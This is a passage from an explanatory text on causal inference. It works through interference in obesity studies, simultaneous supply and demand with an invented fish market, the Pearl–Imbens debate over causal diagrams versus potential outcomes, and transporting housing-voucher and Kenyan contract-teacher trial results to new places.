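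Homophily cannot easily explain this, because the families didn't choose the county. But a county's restaurants and roads may make both residents and newcomers obese, without anyone influencing anyone. Datar and Nicosia controlled for gyms, grocery stores and the like, which explained little. But a later study of the same adolescents, also summarised by USC, found that after more than two years in a county, their risk of obesity was 3.6 percentage points higher if its built environment ranked at the 25th percentile than if it ranked at the 75th.

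Datar, Mahler and Nicosia (2020), in *Association of Exposure to Communities With High Obesity With Body Type Norms*, looked for a mechanism among 401 of the teenagers. Compared with teenagers in other counties, those in counties with above-median obesity had about twice the odds of choosing an overweight or obese figure as the ideal body and 2.33 times the odds of being obese. The second figure fell to 1.75 after controlling for the chosen ideal. The fall is consistent with local norms carrying part of the effect, but it was not statistically significant. The survey also recorded ideals and weight at the same time, so some teenagers may have adjusted their ideal to their own body.

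### When one person's treatment reaches another

If friends influence each other's weight, that influence also complicates studies of obesity treatments. So far, we have assumed that a person's Y(1) and Y(0) depend only on that person's own treatment. Statisticians call it interference when one person's treatment changes another's outcome. There would have been interference in the city's training programme if trainees had taken vacancies from one another.

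With interference, Ann's potential outcome depends on Ben's treatment as well as her own, and we have to write Y(a, b) for her weight when her treatment is a and his is b. She then has four potential outcomes instead of two. If all 30 members of a squadron could affect one another, each would have more than a billion, one for every way of treating some members and not others. Researchers therefore assume a limit, for example that only named friends matter, or only how many of them receive the treatment. In a causal diagram, each person gets a separate set of variables, and some arrows run between people:

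Ben's programme → Ben's weight → Ann's weight ← Ann's programme

The missing arrows are again assumptions that need defending. This diagram has no arrow from Ben's programme directly to Ann's weight, which means assuming that the programme can affect her weight only by changing his. This would be wrong if, for example, Ben passed on the programme's recipes and they helped Ann lose weight even though he lost none.

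Suppose a weight-loss programme takes 4 kilograms off each participant and 1 kilogram off a participant's friend. A trial that randomly enrols one friend from each pair will show a difference of only 3 kilograms, because the friends in the comparison group also lose 1 kilogram each. Offering the programme to everyone would take 5 kilograms off each person, so the trial gives the wrong figure for that policy even though it is randomised. A trial that enrols both friends in some pairs and neither in others would show the full 5 kilograms, provided that influence stays within pairs.

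The dispute over Framingham matters for health spending. Fowler and Christakis imagine a $500 programme that gets one smoker to quit. If the smoker's friend then quits, and that friend's friend does too, the $500 has produced three quitters instead of one. To apply this reasoning to obesity, a health department would need to know how much changing one person's weight changes a friend's. The 57% is an association between friends, on the lowest rung of Pearl's ladder. A friend's weight gain helps to predict a person's own, and the distance results make shared local surroundings an unlikely explanation for most of the association. VanderWeele's analysis makes it plausible that part of the rest is influence, and the academy squadron results show that companions can affect habits that bear on weight. But the friendship records can't be used to work out how large that part is. A trial could measure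 it by enrolling randomly chosen people in a weight-loss programme and also weighing the friends they had named beforehand.

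## Price and quantity in a market

The causal diagram of a market contains a loop, as does the diagram of friends who influence each other's weight. The price affects how much people buy and how much others bring to sell, and those amounts determine the price. Suppose a city has years of records from its fish wharf and wants to know how many crates the wharf would sell at a lower price.

In this invented market, P is the price of a crate in dollars and Q is the number of crates sold in a day:

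Demand: Q = 100 − 2P + u

Supply: Q = 10 + P + v

Each extra dollar makes buyers want two crates fewer and sellers offer one more. The term u stands for everything else that affects buyers, such as holidays, and v for everything else that affects sellers, such as the weather at sea. Both average zero, they vary equally, and they are independent of each other. The price settles where the two amounts are equal. Solving for that point gives:

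P = 30 + (u − v)/3

Q = 40 + (u + 2v)/3

If u and v are each either +9 or −9, the records contain four equally common kinds of day:

| Kind of day | u | v | Price | Crates sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many buyers, big catch | +9 | +9 | $30 | 49 |
| Many buyers, small catch | +9 | −9 | $36 | 37 |
| Few buyers, big catch | −9 | +9 | $24 | 43 |
| Few buyers, small catch | −9 | −9 | $30 | 31 |

The line that best fits these days has a slope of −0.5, which is neither the buyers' −2 nor the sellers' +1. It is a weighted average of the two:

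(1 × variance of u − 2 × variance of v) / (variance of u + variance of v)

The slope is close to −2 when mainly the catch varies, because the daily points then lie near the demand curve, and close to +1 when mainly the buyers vary. If the variance of u were twice that of v, the slope would be zero, and price would seem to have no effect on buyers or sellers.

The city is considering a price of $25, and the answer depends on how the price gets there:

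| How the price comes to be $25 | Crates sold on an average day |
|---|---|
| It happens to be $25 in the records | 42.5 |
| The city caps it at $25 | 35 at most, though buyers want 50 |
| The city pays the boats $15 for each crate | 50 |

### A cost that only the sellers pay

Suppose the city charges the boats a landing fee of $6 a crate. Sellers keep P − 6, so supply becomes Q = 10 + (P − 6) + v. The average price rises from $30 to $32 and average sales fall from 40 crates to 36. The buyers' curve has not moved, so both points lie on it, and its slope is −4/2 = −2. If the city had foreseen the $2 rise but relied on the line through its old records, it would have expected average sales of 39 crates.

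The fee is an instrument for the effect of price on demand, under the same conditions as rainfall in the study of civil war. It would no longer be a valid instrument if the city spent the money on advertising fish, because the fee would then shift demand as well. Similarly, something that shifts only demand can be used to find the supply curve. If a festival makes buyers want six more crates at any price, the price rises by $2 and sales rise by two crates, so the supply curve has a slope of +1, or one more crate for each $1 increase in price.

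The economist Philip Wright published this method in 1928, in an appendix to a book on tariffs. Pearl credits it to Wright's son Sewall, but it is uncertain how much each contributed. In 1930 the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen drew an equally important distinction between imaginable prices and the actual price. In a passage that Imbens quotes, Tinbergen wrote π for "any imaginable price", n(π) for demand at that price and a(π) for supply. He used p for the actual price, at which a(p) = n(p). On the wharf, n(25) is 50 and a(25) is 35, whether or not a crate ever sells for $25.

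In 1943 the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo applied the same distinction to a whole economy. What households spend depends on their income, but their spending is also other people's income, so spending and income affect each other. Haavelmo defined the spending equation as what consumers would spend on average if someone repeatedly gave them a certain total income, and distinguished this from what they actually spend. His teacher, Ragnar Frisch, had told an audience at Yale in 1930 that "nothing is left except a certain way of thinking" once science strips the word "cause" of its mystery.

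All sides in the present dispute claim Haavelmo as a predecessor. Pearl wrote a 2015 article on Haavelmo and "the emergence of causal calculus", and Hünermund and Bareinboim present the graphical methods as built on Haavelmo's work. Imbens finds potential outcomes in Tinbergen and Haavelmo. He adds that later econometricians dropped the notation for hypothetical prices and modelled only observed prices, which made the field's work somewhat less clear until potential outcomes returned around 1990. Heckman and Pinto (2023), in *Econometric Causality*, call their own method Haavelmo's, though they grant that he never used their term for it, "fixing".

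All of them have a case, since Haavelmo's question about consumers contains an equation, an intervention and a potential outcome. Pearl inherited Haavelmo's equations and interventions. But Haavelmo's equations held simultaneously, so variables could affect each other in a loop, and Pearl's standard tools don't allow that.

### Why the standard diagram has no loops

The methods in the earlier cases order the variables with causes before effects and multiply together one factor for each variable. If price and quantity cause each other, the factors are P(p | q) and P(q | p), and their product need not be a probability distribution. Suppose price and quantity can each be high or low and always match. Both factors are then 1 when price and quantity are high and 1 when they are low, so the products add up to 2 instead of 1. Hünermund and Bareinboim, who use only models without loops, also object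 on conceptual grounds that if x causes y, then y cannot cause x at the same instant.

The loop also makes do(P = 25) ambiguous. A structural causal model has one equation per variable, but both of the wharf's equations have quantity on the left, so we have to rearrange one of them to get an equation for price. If we rearrange the supply equation as P ← Q − 10 − v, the intervention deletes it and leaves the demand equation, so Q is 50. If we rearrange the demand equation instead, the intervention deletes that one, and Q is 35.

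Imbens met a version of this difficulty when he tried to draw a market. Arrows from price to quantity and back seemed wrong to him because demand and supply are functions that jointly determine both. A diagram with the functions as nodes seemed closer, but he could not see how do-calculus would handle it. He recommends Pearl and Mackenzie's popular book as an introduction to diagrams but objects to its brief treatment of supply and demand. The book simplifies Wright's diagram and tells readers not to worry about the two-way arrows. Imbens could not tell what the diagram's variables "Demand" and "Supply" were meant to measure.

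Better-chosen variables remove part of the problem. Let D be the amount buyers want and S the amount sellers offer, and let the price follow the solved equation P ← 30 + (u − v)/3. The diagram now has no loop:

u → P ← v, P → D ← u, P → S ← v

Setting P to 25 deletes only the price equation and gives D = 50 and S = 35. Sales records are misleading because u affects both P and D, which creates the back-door path P ← u → D. The landing fee affects P and S directly, but affects D only through P. However, the price equation isn't a separate mechanism, because its coefficient of 1/3 depends on the slopes of both the supply and demand curves. If buyers became less sensitive to price, so that demand was 70 − P + u, the coefficient would change to 1/2. The diagram can therefore be used to analyze a fee or a price cap, but not a policy that changes how buyers respond to price.

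Heckman and Pinto object to deleting any equation from a market. Deleting the supply equation would probably change demand too, they argue, because buyers would face a different kind of market with different expectations. Buyers who know that the wharf runs out of fish at $25 might come early and order more than they need. Heckman and Pinto prefer to keep all the equations and use variables that enter only one of them, as the fee does. That works for predicting the effect of a fee, but to predict the effect of a cap, a city has to assume something about how buyers would behave under one.

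Another way round the loop is to give each variable a date, as Gorbach, de Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Complementary strengths of the Neyman-Rubin and graphical causal frameworks*, point out. Suppose the boats decide how much to catch from yesterday's price, and today's price then adjusts until buyers take the whole catch:

Monday's price → Tuesday's catch → Tuesday's price → Wednesday's catch

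If Monday's price is $26, the boats land 36 crates on Tuesday, which sell at $32. On Wednesday they land 42, which sell at $29, and the price keeps swinging around $30 by smaller amounts. If sellers respond more strongly, with a supply of 3P − 50, the price goes from $26 to $36 to $21 and the swings keep growing. The two curves still cross at $30, so an equilibrium model would predict that price even though the wharf never settles there. Dating the variables also requires records as frequent as the decisions, because monthly averages would mix the days together and bring back the loop between price and quantity.

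A researcher can leave a feedback loop unresolved when it lies outside the question being studied. Gorbach and colleagues give an example in which two background variables affect each other and both affect who gets a treatment. The researcher can draw the two variables as a single node and adjust for both. This would work for a study of training among fishermen that only needed to control for the state of the fish market, but not for a study of demand for fish.

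### Two equilibria, or none

Some researchers have instead extended structural causal models to include loops. Patrick Forré and Joris Mooij have developed a version of do-calculus for these models, in which holding one variable in a loop fixed no longer blocks a path that stays inside the loop. Stephan Bongers, Mooij and others have worked out when the usual results still hold. The main condition is that the equations, and every subset of them, have exactly one solution once the remaining variables are given. The wharf's straight supply and demand lines meet this condition, but other markets may not.

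Suppose that crews stop fishing once they have earned enough, and that together they aim for $1,200 a day. At a price of P dollars, they offer 1,200/P crates. If buyers demand 100 − 2P crates, the market can settle at $20 with 60 crates or at $30 with 40. Something outside the equations determines which, so the equations no longer determine what the records will look like. They don't determine the effect of a change either. If the crews raise their target to $1,232, the two possible prices become $22 and $28. The price therefore rises by $2 if the market was at the lower price and falls by $2 if it was at the higher, unless the market jumps from one to the other. If the crews aim for $1,300, no price works, since buyers never spend more than $1,250 a day.

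Fixing the price still gives a single answer because it removes the feedback between price and quantity that allowed more than one equilibrium. At $25, buyers want 50 crates and the boats offer 48. For other changes, econometricians have to add a rule for choosing between equilibria or, as Heckman and Pinto note, accept a set of possible answers.

### Assumptions that arrows can't express

Imbens gives five reasons why economists prefer potential outcomes to diagrams, and adds that the diagrams lack convincing applications. Pearl (2020) answered all of these points in *On Imbens's Comparison of Two Approaches to Empirical Economics*, working from the first draft of Imbens's essay. They disagree partly about what each framework can express, which logic can settle, and partly about what helps researchers in their work.

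Imbens's main logical complaint concerns assumptions about the shape of a relationship. Economists usually assume that people buy less of something when its price rises, but an arrow from price to demand allows any effect at all. The wharf shows what is at stake. Suppose there is no landing fee, and the city assumes only that both curves are straight and that u and v are uncorrelated. If d is the slope of demand and s the slope of supply, its records then require that

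5 + d + s + 2ds = 0

Almost any value of d satisfies this with some value of s. But if demand slopes down and supply slopes up, d must lie between −5 and −0.5. The slope of the fitted line, −0.5, is therefore the weakest response buyers could have. A diagram can show that u and v are uncorrelated by omitting the two-headed arrow between them, but it can't show the directions of the slopes.

Monotonicity is another restriction of this kind. In the rainfall case, it gave an average effect for the countries that drought pushes into a slump. Imbens points out that he and Donald Rubin raised this difficulty in 1995, in their comment on Pearl's original article. Heckman and Pinto object more broadly that do-calculus cannot use restrictions on functional form, on correlations between error terms, or across equations, and so cannot identify the models that economists use to study how people choose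 jobs and schooling.

In reply, Pearl rejects the term "DAG approach" because his framework is the structural causal model, and the diagram only summarizes it. Since the model defines Y(x) for every x, a researcher can write monotonicity in it exactly as in the potential outcomes framework. He calls it "logically impossible" for one framework to capture the assumption easily and the other not to.

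Each side is right about a different part of the framework. The diagram and do-calculus leave out assumptions such as monotonicity, as Pearl and Mackenzie acknowledge when they describe instruments as a source of "causal information that goes beyond the do-calculus". The full structural causal model can include these assumptions, but an economist who adds monotonicity to it is no longer using the part of the framework that derives results automatically.

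Imbens also says that potential outcomes suit supply and demand, where economists start from functions. Pearl answers that economists originally wrote in equations and adopted potential outcomes late. Tinbergen's n(π) undermines the contrast between the two, because it is a function whose value at each price is a potential outcome.

Pearl and Imbens disagree more seriously about whether a cause must be something that one could manipulate. Imbens does not know what do(obesity = x) means if diet, exercise and surgery would have different effects. Pearl answers that it describes a "virtual intervention" that sets obesity without changing how other things respond to it. The wharf example supports both views. The amount buyers want at $25 is well defined however the price gets there, provided that their response to price stays the same. The amount sold, which is what a city council needs to know,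 is not well defined, because a cap gives 35 crates and a subsidy gives 50.

Imbens's remaining point about expression is that potential outcomes make it easy to allow for effects that differ between people. Pearl correctly replies that structural models without fixed functional forms have assumed such differences from the start, but an example in his own book shows how an equation can hide them. The book estimates what Alice, who has a high school education, six years of experience and a salary of $81,000, would earn with a college degree. It uses linear equations and keeps the unexplained part of her pay unchanged. Imbens objects that someone who earns unusually much without a degree might be ordinary among graduates, because the two groups do different jobs. Written as potential outcomes, the problem has a separate unexplained part for each level of education, so a reader can see that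 the book has assumed the two are equal.

### What helps in practice

Imbens also argues that economists mostly use a few research designs with few variables, and that the conditions for identifying the effect in these designs were worked out long ago. Pearl thinks this is false, because most instruments are valid only with certain controls, and it is hard to tell good controls from bad ones without a diagram. Suppose the city raises its landing fee in summer, when visitors eat more fish. The fee is then a valid instrument only if the analyst controls for season. If she also controls for the number of people who came to buy, the fee is no longer valid. Both the fee, through the price, and the unmeasured u affect how many people come, so the fee and u become correlated among days with equal crowds.

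Imbens doubts that such traps are common among variables measured before the treatment. In Pearl and Mackenzie's example, a study of smoking and lung cancer might control for seat belt use. Their diagram has attitudes to social norms affecting smoking and seat belt use, and attitudes to health affecting seat belt use and cancer. Seat belt use is then a collider, and controlling for it creates bias. But the diagram assumes that attitudes to health don't affect smoking, which Imbens finds very implausible. If they do, the estimate is biased whether or not the researcher controls for seat belt use, and the diagram doesn't show which bias is smaller.

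Gorbach and colleagues constructed an example with the same structure in which adjusting for the collider causes a large error. With their probabilities, the treatment raises the chance of the outcome by 16 percentage points, but the adjusted estimate is about 6 points. (Their article prints both figures with a minus sign, but the probabilities imply that both are positive.) They call this an extreme situation and cite simulations suggesting that the bias is usually small. So the rule about colliders is correct, but for background variables of this kind it probably matters less often than Pearl implies.

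Causal diagrams add little to some of economists' favourite research designs. Suppose a government gives grants to all boats under ten metres long. A researcher can estimate the grants' effect on earnings by comparing boats just under the limit with boats just over it, a method called regression discontinuity. The researcher cannot control for length in the usual way, because no length has both boats with grants and boats without. The method works if the boats' earnings would have changed smoothly with length had there been no grants, a condition that the arrows in a diagram cannot express. Owners might shorten their boats to qualify, so researchers check whether suspiciously many boats are just under the limit.

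Imbens's last point is that potential outcomes researchers have always worked on estimation as well as identification. His example is the propensity score, a person's probability of treatment given the background variables. A theorem shows that adjusting for this one number is enough whenever adjusting for all the variables is enough. Pearl complains that researchers took the score for a way to reduce confounding. The theorem doesn't support that use, since adjusting for the score cannot correct a wrong choice of variables. But a researcher with the right variables still has to make an estimate from a finite sample, and Pearl's work on identification gives her little help with that.

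Pearl concedes "much truth" in the criticism that his framework lacks applications, and blames economists, who heard for years that diagrams were confusing and structural models unscientific. He compares their experiments to an armada in leaky boats without a compass. Imbens replies, in effect, that economists adopt outside methods quickly once they see good examples, as they did with regression discontinuity. But psychologists developed that method in the early 1960s, and economists ignored it for about forty years. So their neglect of diagrams is weak evidence that diagrams are useless, although Imbens is right that examples would persuade them sooner than arguments. The front-door study of tipping in Chicago is one of the few examples so far.

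Hünermund and Bareinboim make a more practical case to economists, which is that a diagram lets a researcher work out whether treatment is as good as random given certain variables, while the potential outcomes framework has her assume it. Algorithms can do this for her, including when she must combine several imperfect data sets. For example, surveys record wages only for people who have jobs. If the diagram implies that wages are unrelated to who works among people of the same education and background, she can weight the wages of employed people by census figures for the whole population. If an unmeasured factor affects both wages and work, the algorithm shows that the diagram isn't enough to estimate everyone's wages this way. In that situation economists have often also assumed a functional form, as Heckman did in his correction for selection.

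### Translating between the frameworks

Recent work mostly treats the approaches as complementary. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) describes structural equations and potential outcomes as formally equivalent under some common assumptions. Gorbach and colleagues give examples where diagrams are awkward to use, such as loops and variables fully determined by other variables, and examples where diagrams make the answer easy to find, such as complicated front-door structures.

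The single-world intervention graph, which *Causal Inference* explains, is one device for joining the two. It splits the treatment into two nodes, one for the value people actually had and one for the value someone imposes, and labels everything downstream as a potential outcome. Heckman and Pinto do nearly the same when they add a "hypothetical variable" to a model and keep the treatment's own equation. They can then ask what would have happened to the people who chose the treatment if they hadn't received it, which the do notation can't express. Both devices resemble Tinbergen's use of separate letters for the imaginable price and the actual one.

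Translation can add unnecessary assumptions. *Causal Inference* gives the example of a study with three variables that each take two values, such as earlier education, enrolment in a training programme and having a job later. Describing one person completely takes seven facts: her education, whether she would enrol at each level of education, and whether she would have a job under each of the four combinations of education and training. A distribution over these seven facts has 127 free numbers. Assuming that nothing unmeasured confounds training and jobs reduces this to 123, while assuming a structural causal model with independent background terms, which may sound no stronger, reduces it to 19.

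None of the 104 extra restrictions is needed to estimate the average effect of the training. Most are cross-world assumptions, like the one needed for the natural direct effect at Berkeley, so no experiment could test them.

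## Housing vouchers in five American cities

The landing fee on the invented wharf measures demand on that wharf, and buyers in the next town may respond differently. Even a perfect experiment has this limitation, and the officials who read its results usually govern other places. Moving to Opportunity, a housing voucher experiment, ran in five American cities at once, so researchers can check whether the result in one city would have predicted the result in another.

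Between 1994 and 1998 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) enrolled 4,604 poor families in Baltimore, Boston, Chicago, Los Angeles and New York. All had children and lived in public or other subsidised housing in districts where at least 40% of people were poor. HUD assigned each family by lottery to one of three groups. The first got counselling and a voucher towards the rent of a private flat. For the first year, they could use the voucher only in districts where fewer than 10% of people were poor. The second got an ordinary voucher that they could use anywhere. The third got no voucher.

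HUD's *The Moving to Opportunity for Fair Housing Demonstration Program Final Impacts Evaluation* (2011) compared the groups ten to fifteen years later. Adults in the restricted-voucher group were about 3 percentage points less likely than those in the control group to be extremely obese and about 3 points less likely to be depressed, though the difference in depression was only marginally significant. They also felt safer. But the evaluation found no effect on whether adults worked or what they earned.

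Young children did gain financially, but the gain became visible only when they grew up. Chetty, Hendren and Katz (2016), in *The Effects of Exposure to Better Neighborhoods on Children*, linked the families to federal tax records. Children who were under 13 when the lottery was held and whose families won the restricted voucher had incomes $1,624 a year higher in their mid-twenties than the control group. Only 48% of these families used the voucher. If the whole gain went to the children who moved, it was $3,477 a year each, or 31% of the control group's average of $11,270. This estimate uses the lottery as an instrument, as Miguel and colleagues used rainfall. The exclusion condition is easier to believe here, because a voucher that a family never used probably had little effect on its children's later income.

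Children who were 13 to 18 at the time of the lottery seem to have gained nothing. Their incomes were $967 lower in the restricted-voucher group than in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. Chetty and colleagues suggest that moving disrupts teenagers' lives, and that they then have too few years in the better district to make up for it.

The estimated effect on young children's earnings was positive in all five cities. If vouchers did nothing, and each city's estimate was equally likely to fall on either side of zero, all five would be positive one time in 32. Other effects differed between cities, and for some outcomes vouchers seemed to help boys in one city and harm them in another. In a lecture on the experiment, *Bringing context into focus*, Rudolph (2018) quotes an official 2003 evaluation's conclusion that with only five cities it was "simply not possible to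 disentangle the underlying factors".

### Marking where two cities differ

Pearl and Bareinboim (2015), in *External Validity*, call an effect transportable if a researcher can calculate it for a new population by combining observational data from that population with experiments done in another. To check this, she draws a selection diagram, which is an ordinary causal diagram with an extra node, S, that points to every variable whose mechanism differs between the two populations.

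Suppose that offering a voucher raises the chance that a child from the family later goes to college by 10 percentage points in families with young children and by 2 points in others. (These figures are invented.) The new city has fewer families with young children, and the researcher believes that this is the only relevant difference:

S → young children → college ← voucher

There is no arrow from S straight to college, so she is assuming that families of the same type would respond alike in both cities. Let x be the voucher offer, z the type of family and y college, and let s mean that we are in the new city. The do-calculus rules from the Chicago tipping case then give:

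1. P(y | do(x), s) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z, s) · P(z | do(x), s)

   This is ordinary probability, splitting families by type.

2. P(y | do(x), z, s) = P(y | do(x), z)

   Rule 1 applies because the type of family blocks the only path from S to college.

3. P(z | do(x), s) = P(z | s)

   Rule 3 applies because a voucher can't change whether a family already had young children.

With an asterisk for quantities in the new city, the result is the transport formula:

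P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) · P*(z)

The trial supplies the first factor and a census of the new city supplies the second. In other words, the researcher averages the effects within groups over the new city's mix of families:

| City | Families with young children | Average effect of the offer |
|---|---|---|
| Where the trial took place | 70% | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6 points |
| New city | 30% | 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4 points |

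An official in the new city who copied the trial's headline figure would expect almost twice the true benefit.

Reweighting by everything that differs between the cities would be a mistake, however. Suppose that half the families in both cities have young children, so the true effect is 6 points in both. In the first city, 80% of families with young children use an after-school club, and in the new city, which has fewer places, only 40% do. No other families use one, and the club has no effect on college. In the first city the voucher effect is 10 points among club families and 3.3 among the rest, a group that includes a few families with young children. Reweighting those two figures to the new city's 20% of club families gives 4.7 points, which is wrong. The diagram shows why:

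S → club ← young children → college

Club is a collider, so S is unrelated to college until the researcher splits families by club. Her best estimate for the new city is the unadjusted 6. Pearl makes the same point with language skill, a stand-in for age that may differ between two cities with the same age structure.

In general, an effect is transportable if a researcher can use the rules to rewrite it so that S appears only in terms without do(), which the researcher can estimate by observing the new population. Pearl reports a proof that this condition is both necessary and sufficient for the effect of one variable on another. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013), also by Bareinboim and Pearl, gives a procedure for deciding whether an effect is transportable in any diagram.

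### Families who cannot find a flat

A voucher is useful only if a landlord accepts it. Among the adults whom HUD followed up, 60.5% of those offered the restricted voucher in Los Angeles had leased a flat with it, compared with 33.4% in Chicago. In Chicago an ordinary voucher doubled the leasing rate, while in New York the rate was about 45% with either kind. Leasing is a mediator, so the selection node now points to a variable that the voucher itself affects:

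voucher → lease → college, S → lease

If nothing unmeasured affects both leasing and college, Pearl gives a formula for this case too:

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) · P*(z | x)

Here z is whether the family leased. Suppose that in the trial 32% of children whose families leased went to college, compared with 20% of children whose families didn't lease and 20% of children in the control group. At Los Angeles's leasing rate, the offer raises college attendance by 0.605 × 12 = 7.3 percentage points. At Chicago's rate, the gain is 4.0 points.

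The formula needs P*(z | x), the share of families in the new city who would lease if offered a voucher. A city that already runs a voucher programme may have a good estimate of it, but one that has never offered vouchers would have to guess. Cities also differ in what families get when they lease. *Effects of a Housing Mobility Experiment on Participants Residential Environments* reports that vouchers improved families' surroundings most in New York and Los Angeles.

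The assumption about unmeasured causes is also doubtful. According to HUD, families who used their vouchers were on average younger, had fewer children and were more dissatisfied with their old neighbourhoods. If they were also more determined in ways nobody measured, the diagram should include a hidden common cause of leasing and college attendance, and the formula fails. The trial also doesn't show how moving would affect families who never managed to lease. Suppose that half the families in a trial lease, and the offer raises college attendance by 6 points overall. In a new city where every landlord accepts vouchers and every family leases, the offer would raise attendance by 12 points if moving helps all families equally, but by 6 if it helps only the kind of family that leased in the trial.

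There is also no formula for applying the trial's results to a new city if S points directly to the outcome, as it would if that city had opened a free college. The city then needs a fair comparison of its own.

Pearl criticizes meta-analysis, the practice of averaging many studies of the same question, when the studies come from different populations. He calls this "averaging apples and oranges to infer properties of bananas". He proposes drawing a selection diagram for each study to find out which parts of its results apply to a new population. A sixth city might use all five trials to estimate how moving affects young children, if it trusted that this effect was the same everywhere, but use only its own leasing rate.

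### Predicting Los Angeles from Boston

Most researchers who analysed Moving to Opportunity either assumed that the voucher had the same effect in every city or estimated each city separately, without using results from one city to learn about another. The epidemiologist Rudolph and colleagues tried an approach between these two. Setting aside the Los Angeles outcomes, they used the Boston families' complete records to predict the effect of the voucher offer in Los Angeles, given the mix of families there. They attributed the difference between the cities to the families (composition) if the prediction matched the actual result, and to the cities themselves (context) if it did not.

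The prediction for dropping out of school was close to the actual result, so Rudolph concluded that the mix of families largely explained why Boston and Los Angeles differed. In a 2018 article in the journal *Epidemiology*, Rudolph and six colleagues applied the method to adolescent boys. The mix of families explained part of the difference between cities in marijuana use and behavioural problems, but not the difference in major depression. *The Price of Growing Up in a Low-Income Neighborhood*, a review of this literature, describes major depression as more likely among boys with vouchers in New York and less likely in Chicago. The data on generalised anxiety disorder did not meet the method's conditions.

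These comparisons have little statistical power. *Improving efficiency in transporting average treatment effects* (2023), by Rudolph and three others, includes figures for behavioural problems among adolescents whose families moved with a voucher:

| | Estimated effect (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| New York, observed | −2.5 | −5.9 to +1.0 |
| Los Angeles, observed | +0.1 | −3.6 to +3.9 |
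| Los Angeles, predicted from New York by an existing method | +3.0 | −10.2 to +16.1 |

The prediction is compatible with the results in both Los Angeles and New York, so it can't show whether the families explain the difference between them. There may not be a difference to explain, since the gap between the two observed effects is about as large as its standard error. The article's purpose was to develop more precise methods, because the existing one adjusts for every characteristic of the families, including those that don't affect the comparison.

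"Context" is also a loose label, because it covers everything the measured characteristics don't explain, including unmeasured differences between the families and chance as well as rents and schools.

In *A novel decomposition to explain heterogeneity in observational and randomized studies* (2022, revised June 2026), Gilbert, Díaz and colleagues tried to divide the differences between cities into parts. They studied about 2,100 boys who were under five when their families enrolled, and looked at whether each had a psychiatric disorder 10 to 15 years later. They left out Baltimore because another housing programme was running there at the same time. For the other four cities, they estimated the effect of moving with a voucher for every combination of one city's families, one city's access to less poor schools and one city's other conditions. Only four of these 64 combinations exist.

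The mix of families accounted for 62% of the variation among these estimates, access to schools for 5%, and everything else for 33%. The 62% and 33% figures have standard errors of about 11 points. The standard error of the total variation is larger than the estimate itself, so the percentages may divide up a difference that hardly exists. They also depend on the assumption that boys with similar recorded characteristics would respond alike whichever city they came from. Gilbert and colleagues, who include Rudolph, say the 2018 article partly explained the differences in depression and anxiety, which is a more favourable account than the one in Rudolph's own lecture. The evidence supports adjusting for the mix of families before applying a result to a new city, but it is too imprecise to show that this adjustment is enough.

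### Contract teachers in Kenya

Both the families and the local conditions differed between the American cities, whereas an experiment in Kenya kept the pupils alike and changed who ran the programme. Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, studied 192 state primary schools in 2010 and 2011. A lottery assigned 64 schools an extra teacher on a fixed-term contract managed by the charity World Vision, 64 an extra teacher on the same terms managed by the government, and 64 no extra teacher. Contract teachers earned $67 or $121 a month, compared with an average of $261 for civil service teachers, and in principle they had to perform well to keep their jobs.

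After adjusting for scores before the programme, which happened to be higher in the government's schools, pupils' test scores rose by 0.18 standard deviations in the charity's schools and 0.02 in the government's. Without the adjustment, the gains are 0.15 and 0.12. Adjusting is reasonable, since Bold and colleagues checked the lottery and the tests and found no fault that would explain the imbalance. But the adjusted gap of 0.16 has a standard error of about 0.1, so the evidence that the charity did better is moderate.

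J-PAL's *The Effect of a Contract Teacher Program Scale-up on Student Learning*, a summary from a research network that promotes such trials, lists differences in how the charity and the government ran the programme. Teachers were in class 73% of the time under the charity and 63% under the government. Their pay was delayed by an average of two months under the charity and three under the government. Four months into the trial, the government also hired 18,000 contract teachers nationwide, and the teachers' union demanded permanent posts for them. Although the contract had the same wording in both groups of schools, teachers in the trial's government schools were more likely to identify with the union and less likely to believe that their contract depended on their performance.

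In a selection diagram, the difference between the two managers points to effort:

contract → effort → scores, S → effort

Pupils' background can't explain the gap, because the lottery spread it evenly across the groups. Reweighting by background would therefore have predicted the same gain under the government as under the charity. The formula for mediators might have done better, but only with knowledge of how hard teachers would work under a government contract, which nobody could have measured before the government hired any.

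### When a mechanism changes with the policy

The operation do(x) relies on modularity, which means that one can change one equation without changing the others. The philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright argued in her 2007 book *Hunting Causes and Using Them* that many systems don't have this property. Her example is a carburettor, in which the shape of a single chamber affects several causal relationships, so an engineer who alters it to change one relationship will change others too. Social arrangements may work the same way. A housing authority that hands out vouchers may also change how landlords set rents, because the same market produces both outcomes.

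The economist Robert Lucas made a related argument in 1976, now known as the Lucas critique. Relationships in past data reflect what people chose to do when they expected past policies to continue. If a government changes its policy, people change their expectations and choices, and the old relationships may break down. For example, past data might show that unemployment falls when prices rise faster than usual. If a government tries to exploit this by raising inflation permanently, workers come to expect it and ask for higher wages, and unemployment returns to where it was. The Kenyan teachers' loss of faith in their contracts fits the same pattern. *Scaling-up Proven Education Interventions* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2012), an earlier brief on the trial, quotes the economist Daron Acemoglu's warning that evidence on the effects of a policy change is not enough to gauge what will happen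 when a government adopts it.

Defenders of Pearl's framework reply that it makes the assumption explicit. Hünermund and Bareinboim write that mechanisms are assumed to stay the same unless someone intervenes on them. In a selection diagram, the absence of an arrow from S to a variable means that the variable's mechanism is assumed to be the same in both places. A critic who expects rents to respond can add an arrow from S to rent, then use the rules to check whether a formula still exists and what it requires.

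This is a good answer when both places exist. If Chicago's landlords behave differently from those in Los Angeles, a researcher can count leases in each city and use the mediator formula, provided its other conditions hold. Cartwright's objection then becomes a dispute about a particular arrow, which researchers can investigate. The answer is much weaker when the second population is the same city after an untried policy. The researcher can draw an arrow from S to rent, but she can't observe the new rents, and the diagram doesn't predict them.

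Suppose a city offers restricted vouchers to every poor family. Its richer districts have 600 vacant flats that a voucher would cover, and moving to one raises a child's chance of going to college by 12 percentage points. If the city offers vouchers to 1,000 families and 600 of them lease, the average gain across all the families offered a voucher is 7.2 points. If it offers them to 10,000 families and still only 600 can lease, the average gain falls to 0.7 points. Landlords may build more flats, or they may raise the rent and push out tenants without vouchers.

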